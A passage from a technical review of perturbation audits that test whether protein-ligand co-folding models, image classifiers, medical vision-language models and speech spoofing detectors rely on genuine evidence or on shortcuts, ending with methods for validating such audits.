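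Feldman and colleagues ran the same test on ESMFold, a 2023 model that predicts structures from a single sequence without an alignment. Its predictions changed sharply as the share of replaced residues rose from 20% to 40%. For one protein with 40% of its residues replaced, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. ESMFold's greater sensitivity does not mean that its structures for mutated sequences are correct, and it is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins.

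They also tested 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, and mutated the regions that control the switch. Below the 40% level, AlphaFold 3 mostly kept its original prediction. This is better evidence than the random substitutions provide, because experiments have shown that changes in these regions matter.

### What an unchanged prediction shows

Both studies test models that must output a structure for any input. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, and a protein model has to give every atom a position even if the real protein would never fold. A reviewer of Masters and colleagues objected that developers built co-folding models for pairs already known to bind, so their failure to recognise non-binders is unsurprising. The objection is fair for the pose, but it does not justify overlapping atoms, and the model could have placed the ligand elsewhere on the protein's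 surface.

The confidence score is the one output that could warn users of a wrong prediction. Another reviewer noted that the ligand's score was above 90 for the intact proteins and below 90 for the altered ones, and argued that only predictions above 90 deserve discussion. Masters and colleagues replied that about 80% of AlphaFold 3's predictions for the intact CASF complexes are correct, but fewer than 5% reach a score of 90. The reviewer's rule would therefore exclude most of the correct predictions.

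Confidence is a limited guide to accuracy even for ordinary complexes. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven co-folding models, including Boltz-2 (2025), generating 25 predictions per complex. When a complex had both correct and incorrect predictions, choosing the one with the highest confidence in the protein-ligand interface succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. Agreement among the 25 poses was a better sign of a correct prediction, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.757 for confidence. But agreement might not help with an altered pocket, because a model that has memorised a pose could reproduce it 25 times.

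**What a matched control would add.** The main text of Masters and colleagues doesn't describe a control with equivalent mutations outside the pocket. They would need one to support their further claim that the models place ligands by the overall sequence instead of by local interactions, though not to show that a ligand placed in a pocket filled with phenylalanine is in the wrong place.

As a control for CDK2, the auditor could also replace 11 residues far from ATP with phenylalanine, choosing ones of the same types and about equally buried. If the model leaves ATP in place in both cases, it may be insensitive to a few substitutions anywhere in the protein. The control would also help to interpret the poses that did move. Suppose disrupting the pocket lowers the share of correct poses from 78% to 47%. If the control lowers it only to 75%, nearly all of the loss is specific to the pocket,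 and the model has learned something about local contacts. If the control also lowers it to 47%, the model is fragile to substitutions in general, and the loss is not specific to the pocket.

After the auditor changes the pocket, a database search still finds the same related proteins, whose pockets are intact. The perturbation therefore removes the evidence from the sequence but leaves a redundant copy in the alignment. Masters and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason the predictions did not change. Feldman and colleagues checked whether their results came from reusing the old alignments, but new searches with the mutated sequences made AlphaFold 3 slightly less responsive, as expected if the search finds the same relatives.

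The alignment cannot fully explain the errors, because Chai-1 made the same ones and, according to the replies in the peer review file, does not use an alignment. Chai-1 could still recognise a kinase from the rest of the sequence. A direct test would alter both the pocket and its columns in the alignment, and compare the effect with that of the same double change elsewhere.

**The fold as legitimate evidence.** Nearly all kinases bind ATP in the same place, so a model that recognises the fold can locate the site without using the side chains. This prediction is usually right for natural proteins, and the fold is also part of the binding mechanism because it shapes the backbone that ATP touches. Relying on the fold becomes a shortcut when the ligand binds somewhere else.

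Allosteric ligands, which bind away from the main site, test this without any artificial sequence. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters used Boltz-1 to rerun a study by Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins, each with known structures for both main-site and allosteric ligands. Boltz-1 placed most of the main-site ligands correctly but missed most of the allosteric ones by more than 10 Å. Nittinger and colleagues attribute such errors to models putting the allosteric ligand in the main pocket. The structures were probably in the training data, so the many examples of main-site ligands seem to have outweighed the few that showed the correct allosteric site. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* reports a similar drop in accuracy for AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on allosteric kinase ligands.

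**Unnatural sequences.** No natural kinase has 11 phenylalanines around its ATP site, and few proteins survive the replacement of 40% of their residues, so these inputs lie far outside the training data. A model that had learned the forces between atoms should still predict the outcome correctly, which makes the tests a fair check of the claim that these models have learned physics. The tests are a poor guide to how a model handles changes of one or two residues, which are the mutations that matter in medicine and for which researchers have measurements.

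### Natural mutations and newer models

The evidence from natural mutations is mixed, and most of it concerns Boltz-2, which predicts both a ligand's pose and how strongly it binds. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* compared its predictions with measured potencies, including potencies against drug-resistant kinase mutants. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used only each inhibitor's average potency. A model that summed a kinase term and an inhibitor term also did worse than Boltz-2. Boltz-2 underestimated the potency of strong binders and overestimated that of weak ones.

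This is a success on the kind of interaction the additive shortcut cannot capture. But the correlation reflects differences between inhibitors and between kinases as well as the effects of mutations. Some of the measurements may also have been in Boltz-2's training data, which draw heavily on ChEMBL.

*BoltzOmics* tests Boltz-2 separately on normal and mutated proteins, using two ion channels, a drug-metabolising enzyme and the cancer-related protein HER2. Boltz-2's average correlation with experiment was about 0.75 for the normal proteins and between 0.48 and 0.60 for the mutants. It still outperformed every other method on the mutants, including DeepDTA, which had a correlation of about 0.34.

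Bret et al. found that Boltz-2 was very good at separating true binders from false ones in a difficult set of screening results, but its yes-or-no predictions hardly changed when they mutated key residues of the binding site. In some cases the predictions stayed the same even when they swapped in a different protein, which suggests that the ligand alone determined them. Consistent with this explanation, *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 identified binders best for the targets whose binders most resembled ligands in ChEMBL.

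*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured deformations in protein shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 had similarly limited accuracy, especially for the mutations that disturb the structure most.

### Tests on new complexes

Results on structures that were unpublished when the models were trained offer some support for co-folding. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* used 489 good-quality structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a protein domain of the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for the docking program DOCK3.7. The co-folding models placed ligands unlike any in their training data about as accurately as familiar ones.

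This shows that the models do more than copy stored poses. They may still not work out the ligand's position from the pocket's atoms, because up to 326 molecules from the same project were public before the training cutoffs, and the new ligands bind in the same site. The study also contains a natural version of the altered-pocket test. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had swung open, and only 4 of the 19 in which the backbone had twisted. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly in a pocket of the wrong shape, much as it had in the mutated pockets.

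The same study tested whether scores could separate binders from non-binders among molecules that chemists had made and measured. AlphaFold 3's confidence had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.61 on three target proteins, not much better than guessing. Boltz-2's predicted affinity did much better, at 0.84, about 0.71 and 0.68, roughly level with docking overall. AlphaFold 3's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether a molecule binds. This weakens the defence that users could spot an impossible complex by its low score.

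According to Blopig's *The First OpenBind Blind Challenge*, entrants in this blind test have until 16 December 2026 to predict the structures of 400 compounds bound to a Zika virus target. The test will measure accuracy on new ligands, but it cannot replace an audit with altered pockets, because a model could do well by finding the usual binding site.

### Can the architecture learn physical forces?

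If the failures come from the training data, adding examples of destabilised proteins might help, as Feldman and colleagues suggest. *Boltz-1 as a force field*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, examines the architecture instead. It treats Boltz-1 as a model of the energy of a set of atoms and finds that the model learns energies poorly because of how it encodes the distances between atoms. Simple changes to that encoding improved the results considerably. These changes remove one obstacle, but a model also needs training data that reward correct energies. The relevant test is whether a retrained version moves the ligand out of a ruined pocket.

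*Boltz-Perturb* instead traces the problem to how Boltz-2 generates poses. When given the true coordinates, the model already treats correct poses as plausible, but it often fails to generate them. Hasyim's results for Boltz-2 lie in between. He developed a way to sample the model's range of possible structures, including rare ones, and found physically reasonable shape changes alongside a strong preference for states close to the training data.

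Masters and colleagues kept only the most confident of AlphaFold 3's five structures for each complex. If a model placed the ligand outside the pocket 10% of the time, five independent samples would all miss this 59% of the time, and keeping only the most confident structure could hide it even when one sample showed it. An auditor could instead generate a few hundred structures before and after each change and compare the share with the ligand in the pocket. For ATP in CDK2, the simulations predict that this share will fall moderately in the glycine pocket and to zero in the phenylalanine pocket. A model trained on crystal structures will probably start far above the simulated 0.61, because nearly every ligand in its training data is bound. The order and rough size of the falls are therefore a fairer test than the exact values.

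## Audits of image and audio models

People can usually point to the evidence in a photograph or a medical scan, so researchers have audited dozens of image models on thousands of inputs. There are fewer audits of audio models, but synthetic speech detectors are a clear example of models that respond strongly to changes outside the region where the evidence should be.

### Object photographs

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each picture. The researchers then added noise to either the object or the background, with equal strength per pixel. They did this ten times at each of seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 12% to 82% of the full brightness range. Every model classified at least 90% of the clean pictures correctly, so accuracy without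 noise hardly distinguished them.

On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, but the difference depended on the training method. ResNets trained adversarially, on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, far below ordinary ResNets. The strength of the changes made little difference. Earlier work had linked vulnerability to such changes with reliance on backgrounds, which might suggest that adversarial training would increase reliance on the object. Contrastive training, in which a model learns to match pairs such as a picture and its caption, also lowered relative foreground sensitivity.

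The results also varied by object class. For ships, background noise often did more harm than noise on the ship itself, and heat maps suggested that the models were using water and coastlines. For birds, the maps highlighted branches and feeders. But the maps were little help in comparing models, because their overlap with the objects was similar even when the models' sensitivity scores were very different.

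Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on the larger Salient ImageNet dataset, adding noise either to the core region or to everything outside it. Their metric, relative core sensitivity, uses the same formula as relative foreground sensitivity. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.44 to 0.38 in ResNets. This agrees with the RIVAL10 result, although the two studies share authors and both use ImageNet pictures.

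Their results for transformers are harder to reconcile with RIVAL10. Transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional models 0.41, so the transformers relied relatively more on the surroundings. In RIVAL10, this was sometimes true under weak noise, but as the noise got stronger, the transformers' foreground sensitivity rose while the ResNets' stayed about the same. Singla and colleagues used a single noise level, close to the second weakest of the seven in RIVAL10. With stronger noise, they might have found a smaller gap or even the opposite order. Their masks also came from the features of one network, so they may match the regions that similar networks use more closely than the regions that transformers use.

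Two of their models, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, differed by only 0.37 percentage points in accuracy on clean images but by 9.23 points when noise covered everything outside the core region. Training can also change how much a model relies on the surroundings without reducing its accuracy on clean images. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models with noise outside the core region in some batches and a penalty for sensitivity to that area. Accuracy with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same (74.4% before and 75.0% after). The models had been trained on this kind of noise, but they did not become more tolerant of noise in general, since their accuracy with noise on the core region fell from 12.1% to 9.0%.

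### Swapping chest X-rays

Unlike object classifiers, medical models that answer questions about images can use the question itself as a shortcut. If most questions that name a disease come with an image that shows it, a model can do well by always answering yes.

Lotfinia and colleagues audited eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For 452 of them, the finding in question is present and a radiologist has marked it with a box. Another 1,400 are about a finding or any acute abnormality, and the correct answer is yes for 650 of these and no for 750. The remaining 696 are about whether a sentence from a medical report describes the image.

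Five of the systems receive both the image and the question. Two language models receive only the question and serve as controls. The eighth system, RAD-DINO, receives only the image and uses a simple classifier for each finding.

The table gives each system's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that changed when the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The swaps cover the 1,852 questions about findings. The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change, apart from small discrepancies caused by unanswered questions.

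| System | Accuracy | Changed, same-label swap | Changed, opposite-label swap | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
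| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

*On the 1,852 questions about findings only.

Lotfinia and colleagues divide the systems into three groups, judged by how often their answers change. The top four use the image, as their answers change much more often when the label changes than when it stays the same. Mistral-Small is unstable, since its answers change about as often in both cases. The last three ignore the image. The language models do so because they receive no image, but LLaVA-Med receives every X-ray and still answers yes to every question. The researchers set the grouping rule before they ran the opposite-label swap, and each system stayed in its group on 1,380 questions from another dataset, CheXpert.

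Neither size nor medical training predicts which group a system is in. Mistral-Small is by far the largest, with 119 billion parameters, while MedGemma-1.5 has only 4 billion and uses the image. The two medical systems that receive images are in different groups.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model uses the image. The question-only version of MedGemma scored higher than two of the systems that received the X-rays. On the 452 questions with a marked finding, it scored 91.8%, more than Gemma-4, because it answers yes to nearly every question about a finding and yes is the correct answer to all 452.

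Even the four systems that use the image kept roughly half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap, when those answers had become wrong. This looks like evidence that they often answer from the question, but weak diagnostic skill could produce the same result. SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the new images, so the balanced accuracy there, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, is $(1 + \text{SSP})/2$. This gives

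$$\frac{1 + 0.227}{2} = 61.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + 0.418}{2} = 70.9\%$$

for Qwen3-VL and RAD-DINO. Their balanced accuracies on the original images were 62.3% and 68.5%. Both systems therefore read the replacement X-rays about as well as the originals, which is what a mediocre reader who examined every image would do. RAD-DINO cannot answer from the question at all, and it still kept 40% of its answers.

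The swaps are more useful for telling apart systems that perform at chance. LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small both have a balanced accuracy of about 50% on the questions that need the image, but one never changes its answer after a swap, and the other changes it without following the label.

Replacing the whole image is less informative. When Lotfinia and colleagues used random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, every answer that Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 gave to a question about a finding was "no". Their accuracy was therefore the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. Gemma-4 also refused to answer most questions when shown the cat, often stating that the picture showed no chest.

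*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) replaced each image in medical and general benchmarks with a very similar one. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general ones. The contrast probably overstates how much more the models rely on images for general questions than for medical ones. On four medical benchmarks, one of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored only 56.5% with the real images, so it could not have lost 61 points. The rule for choosing a replacement also requires only that the two images have different recorded answers. These may be answers to different questions, in which case the original answer could still be correct for the new image.

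### Covering the radiologist's box

To test reliance on the marked region itself, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle and compared the result with an equal rectangle elsewhere. For the four systems that use the image, the shares of correct answers that changed were:

| System | Box covered | Far corner covered | Matched position covered | Difference between box and matched position, in points (95% interval) |
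|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 18.2 (13.5 to 23.7) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.8 (15.1 to 24.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 4.0 (0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.5 (1.4 to 5.7) |

All four respond more to the box than to either control, but Qwen3-VL only barely. The systems also rank differently than in the swap results. RAD-DINO follows the label best when the whole image changes but responds least of the four when the marked region is masked, so its ranking for reliance on the evidence would depend on which test an auditor ran. It may use signs spread over the whole chest, or other diseases and devices that accompany the finding. It may also use several sources of evidence, so that covering one does not change its answer.

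Results varied widely between findings. Covering the box almost never changed an answer about lung opacity (0% to 4% in the four systems), but it changed 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5's answers about oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. That figure is hard to interpret because the boxes for oedema are poor. Two radiologists each rated 15 of them, and neither judged more than one to cover the main location of the finding. For an enlarged heart, where both radiologists judged every box accurate, covering the box changed 48.0% of answers from Gemma-4 and 35.1% from MedGemma-1.5, but only 3.0% from Qwen3-VL and 1.0% from RAD-DINO.

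The type of X-ray mattered for Gemma-4 in particular. Covering the box changed 72.1% of its answers on images taken from back to front, but only 21.0% on images taken from front to back, which doctors mostly use for sicker patients who need a portable machine. The two sets contain different mixtures of findings, so this difference does not show that Gemma-4 relies less on the boxed region when patients are sicker.

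**Confidence.** Lotfinia and colleagues found that all four systems were less confident when their answers depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered and 93.5% for those that did not. For RAD-DINO the figures were 68.7% and 91.2%. Part of this difference is expected, because a smaller change can overturn an answer that starts near 50%. Even so, keeping only the most confident answers would not select the ones that depend on the marked region. Comparing the change in log-odds would be a fairer test, since it does not require the answer to flip.

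Two radiologists answered the same questions for 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image fell behind the radiologists mainly on X-rays without the finding, wrongly answering yes for 40% to 49% of them.

When the radiologists read the images with the box covered, one changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13.3%. The three language systems that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. Lotfinia and colleagues had asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image if necessary, so the rates partly measure how much evidence lay outside the box. The two radiologists' rates differed almost threefold, so there is no single correct rate for a model to match, and a low rate alone does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut.

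### Erasing lesions

Covering a lesion with a black rectangle does not show that the lesion is absent, so a model may reasonably keep its answer. Gurram avoided this ambiguity by inpainting the lesion, which changes the correct answer to "no". His main test has 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans. Of these, 219 have a lesion outlined by an expert and 288 are healthy images.

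He ran nine frontier models on 31 October 2026, and they still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. MedScope-4B, a small model that he trained on pairs of original and edited images, reported 9.6%. The table shows a selection. The Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) is how much more often a model denies the finding or refers the case when an edit erases the lesion than when the same edit is made elsewhere.

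| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Reports an erased lesion | Reports a lesion in a healthy image | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

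The share of erased lesions that a model still reports is not enough to judge the model. In the last row, Qwen2.5-VL reports even fewer erased lesions than MedScope-4B, but it also misses most of the real ones.

Gurram tested three of the frontier models on 150 cases with a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning or higher image resolution. The models still reported 36.8% to 66.2% of the erased lesions.

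He concludes that frontier models often answer from the question instead of the image. The fourth column suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A model that used only the question would report a lesion equally often in erased and healthy images, but each of the nine models reported one 25 to 34 percentage points more often in the erased images. The two sets contain different proportions of each scan type, which may account for some of this gap. The models may also respond to signs of disease that the edit left behind, since trainee physicians who read a sample of the erased images still saw the finding in more than half of their readings. The colonoscopy result is the clearest, because the physicians' readings suggest that those polyps were successfully erased. The frontier models reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B.

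MedScope-4B's advantage depends on the paired images. When Gurram left them out of the first stage of training, the model's ESG fell from 0.741 to 0.279. Adding healthy images instead, so that "no" was the right answer equally often, gave an ESG of only 0.215. A version trained on erased lesions without control edits learned to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. When an unfamiliar tool had edited another part of the image, it answered "no" for 43.2% of intact lesions, compared with 16.0% to 23.2% for versions trained with control edits.

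**Pneumothorax.** On one external test, MedScope-4B missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Its first stage of training had included only four images with a pneumothorax, and the validation set had none, so validation could not reveal the failure. Gurram then retrained the model with pneumothorax patients in every stage. The new version found 53 of 100 cases in new patients, wrongly reported a pneumothorax in 5 of 100 healthy ones, and did about as well as before on the main test.

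The failure limits what the model's high ESG can show. ESG measures the response to the lesions in the test, and a model can respond very well to those while failing to detect another disease. Over the whole external set, MedScope-4B was correct on 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Gurram, the study's only author, also built MedScope-4B, the model that did best in it. The main test used an editing tool that MedScope-4B had trained with, which gave it an advantage. He registered the main comparisons in advance and repeated the test on 125 cases with two tools the model had never seen. Its ESG fell from 0.752 with the familiar tool to 0.664 and 0.640, both still higher than the scores of the three leading frontier models he compared it with.

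### Masking retinal lesions and surgical instruments

*When Evidence Vanishes* (October 2026) is about distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the answers of a larger one. Ordinary distillation uses only intact images, but the paper's method also uses images with the evidence masked. It trains the small model to lose support for the correct answer when the larger model does.

In one test, a model predicts whether a marked part of the retina contains hard exudates, fatty deposits left by leaking blood vessels. The score is the drop in log-odds of the correct answer when a mask covers that part, minus the drop when a random mask of equal area covers another part. Accuracy on the intact images was 80.50% after ordinary distillation and 80.39% after the new method, but the score rose from 0.786 to 2.023. In typical cases with exudates, the odds of the correct answer were therefore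 about $e^{0.786} \approx 2.2$ times as high under the random mask as under the relevant one after ordinary distillation, and $e^{2.023} \approx 7.6$ times as high after the new method.

The small model was trained with black masks, so it could have learned to react to a black patch in the place named by the question. The researchers tested this by inpainting the region instead of blacking it out. The score was then 0.778 for ordinary distillation and 1.200 for the new method, so only about a third of the original improvement remained. Some of the original improvement was probably a learned reaction to black masks, although inpainting may also have left more evidence in the image than masking did.

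Training on a task can weaken a model's response to the evidence for that task. For the small model InternVL-2B, the score fell from 2.750 before any training on the retinal task to 1.330 after standard fine-tuning on the correct answers. Its accuracy also fell, from 77.7% to 71.4%.

On surgical images, a random mask reduced accuracy more than half as much as covering the instruments did, and the model acquired this sensitivity to masks during training. After ordinary distillation, the small model scored 72.7% on intact images and 51.3% with random masks, while the untrained model scored 68.0% and 68.7%. An instrument can cover much of a surgical image, so a random mask of the same area may hide useful context, or large black areas may disrupt the trained model's predictions.

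### Silence in recordings of speech

A model can rely more on the region outside the prior than on the region inside it. Spoofing detectors decide whether a recording contains a real human voice or synthetic speech, so the obvious prior region is the speech itself. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) applied an attribution method to one such detector and found recordings where the detector gave most weight to the intervals without speech. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that the length of these intervals alone might be enough for a reliable decision.

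*ASVspoof 2021* (2022), by the organisers of the main competition for synthetic speech detectors, reports the effect of cutting non-speech intervals from test recordings, either at the two ends or between words. Cutting the intervals at the ends made synthetic speech much harder to detect, and these intervals carried more information than the pauses between words.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, compared several kinds of change on a newer detector, which combines a large pre-trained speech model, XLS-R-300M, with a classifier called RawGAT-ST:

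| Property | Change |
|---|---|
| Non-speech intervals | Add 4 seconds of silence or white noise at the start or end |
| Frequencies | Remove a band (0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz), or lower the sampling rate to 8 kHz |
| Loudness and noise | Add white noise at three strengths, or change the peak volume |

Changing the non-speech intervals affected performance most, and Rubio and colleagues conclude that these intervals are a dominant shortcut. They also found that non-speech intervals differed strongly between the real and synthetic recordings in the training data, which explains how a detector could have learned this shortcut.

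The comparison of effect sizes is less secure than the conclusion because the changes to the audio are not matched in strength. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that four seconds of silence is far longer than the intervals in the training data, and there is no obvious way to determine how much white noise or filtering would be equally disruptive. Many detectors also process only a fixed length of audio. If this one does, silence at the start could push some or all of the speech out of the part it processes, and the drop in performance would then come from lost speech.

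A matched audit could replace half a second of non-speech with recorded room noise of the same length and volume, then do the same to half a second of speech. A stronger test would swap the silent ends of a real and a synthetic recording. If the detector then labeled each recording according to its silent ends rather than its voice, that would be strong evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

Silence can be relevant, because a speech synthesiser may leave traces in the pauses it produces. A detector that uses these traces is using real evidence, even though they lie outside the prior region. But a forger can trim the silence from the ends of a recording in seconds, so a detector that depends on that silence is easy to defeat, whether or not the silence contains traces of synthesis.

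### Comparing model types across studies

These audits measure different things, even when their scores look alike:

| Study | Disturbed evidence | Control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | Noise on the object | Noise on the background | Loss of accuracy |
| Singla and colleagues | Noise on the core region | Noise on everything else | Loss of accuracy |
| Lotfinia and colleagues, swaps | X-ray with the opposite label | X-ray with the same label | Correct answers that change |
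| Lotfinia and colleagues, masks | Black rectangle on the box | Equal rectangle elsewhere | Correct answers that change |
| Gurram | Inpainted lesion | Same shape inpainted elsewhere | Denials and referrals |
| *When Evidence Vanishes* | Mask on the lesion or instrument | Random mask of equal area | Change in log-odds, or loss of accuracy |
| Rubio and colleagues | Filtering, added noise or changed volume | Added silence or noise at the ends, not matched in size | Change in performance |

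MedGemma-1.5-4B appears in two of them. Covering the radiologist's box changed its answers 27.9 percentage points more often than covering a corner did, and its ESG in Gurram's test was 0.283. The similarity between these figures is a coincidence, because the two scores treat a model's original mistakes differently. Gurram's test also includes other kinds of scan, gives the model tools for zooming and adjusting contrast, and lets it refer a case to a doctor.

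The test format can affect a score as much as the model does. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.5% of questions correctly on the four medical benchmarks that Zafar and colleagues used, but was correct on only 14.4% of Gurram's images with a lesion. The tasks differ, but an older model may also struggle with a format that requires tool calls and a fixed answer structure. A low ESG for such a model is weak evidence of how it ordinarily uses images.

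Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies, but they don't support a simple ranking of model types. Whether transformers or convolutional networks rank higher depends on the strength of the noise. Among the chest X-ray systems, the image-only classifier ranks first on the swap test, but on the mask test it ranks last among the systems that use the image. The training method has a more consistent effect, since adversarial training, distillation and paired images all changed reliance by more than accuracy would suggest.

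Training on one kind of disturbance does not reliably improve a model's response to another. MedScope-4B lost some of its advantage with new editing tools, and the distilled model lost most of its improvement under inpainting. Zafar and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to change its answer when a similar image replaced the original. When they cut each image into patches and shuffled them, the trained model kept its answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. A fair comparison of model types would therefore use disturbances that none of the models had trained on.

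The chest X-rays would be a good place to start, because the boxes and both kinds of swap already exist. Researchers could inpaint each box and its matched control, run Gurram's frontier models and the eight systems of Lotfinia and colleagues on the same images, and record log-odds wherever the model provides them. The choice of images, editing tool or score could then no longer explain differences between the models.

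## Testing whether the audit itself works

An audit can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut, and it can report a difference between two regions that the model treats alike. Neither error is visible in the audit's results, so the auditor has to test the procedure on cases where the model's reliance on each region is already known.

| Test | What the auditor does | Expected result | What a failure means |
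|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcut | Trains one model with a false cue and one without | The scores differ, and more so for a stronger cue | The audit misses this kind of shortcut |
| Placebo region | Treats an arbitrary region of the same size and shape as the prior region | A neutral score | The score reflects size, shape or position |
| Randomised weights | Audits untrained copies of the model | A neutral score | The score reflects the architecture or the operator |
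| No access to the input | Audits a system that never receives the disturbed part | No response | The software contains an error, or the answers vary by chance |
| Evidence check | Asks experts to look for the evidence in disturbed inputs | They find it no more often than in inputs that never had it | An unchanged prediction may be correct |
| Unfamiliar tool | Repeats the audit with an operator that nobody used to train the model or develop the audit | The same conclusion | The result depends on the tool |
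| Fixed rules | Writes down the scores and thresholds before running the audit | The planned analysis supports the claim | The result may come from choosing among analyses |
| Shifted data | Compares the scores with accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works | Models with better scores lose less accuracy | The audit says little about how the model will perform elsewhere |

### Models with a planted shortcut

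Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a planted-shortcut test for heat maps over text. They sampled texts from two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, inserted made-up words and set the labels according to these words. In the simplest version, one word meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, a word affected the label only if a second word was also present, and in another the label depended on the order of two words. Adding the altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. They then trained one model on the enlarged dataset and one on the original.

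Before testing any heat map, they checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every model trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7%, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. Without this check, an audit that correctly finds no reliance on a planted cue could be mistaken for a failed one, because a model may not learn the cue. On ordinary test texts, the shortcut lowered accuracy by 0.6 points or less on average, so those scores gave almost no sign of it.

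Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular heat-map settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts. A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also evaluated explanations as debugging tools.

The same method would work for a drug-target audit, and it could expose a weakness in ISAAC. Suppose researchers insert a five-residue tag outside the pocket of some proteins, let the tag determine the label, and train a model that relies only on the tag. If a tagged protein has 600 residues, 85 of them in the pocket, and each control disturbs 20 of the other 515 at random, a control hits the tag only about 18% of the time. The median control response, which ISAAC uses, will therefore usually be zero. The pocket response is also zero, so ISAAC's convention gives a score of 0.5, higher than DeepDTA's 0.441. With enough draws, averaging the sizes of the responses instead of taking medians would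 lower the score to 0, which is correct for a model that ignores the pocket.

A graded test is more demanding than a comparison of two models because it also checks whether the score rises with the strength of the shortcut. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on their method, OSCAR, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. OSCAR looks for shortcuts that people may be unable to see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. It compares three models: the one under test, a baseline trained on data where the label and sex are unrelated, and a model trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks image regions by their average importance in heat maps. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the baseline's does, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut.

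Achara and colleagues tried this with OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI. They report that the correlations between rankings were stable across training seeds and changed with how strongly the label was associated with sex in the training data. OSCAR uses heat maps rather than perturbations, so this result does not validate a perturbation audit, but the same experimental design can be applied directly to one.

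OSCAR also needs a neutral value. All three models may rank regions similarly just because their heat maps highlight the same prominent structures. A partial correlation removes part of this shared agreement. If $T$ is the tested model, $S$ the sex predictor and $B$ the baseline,
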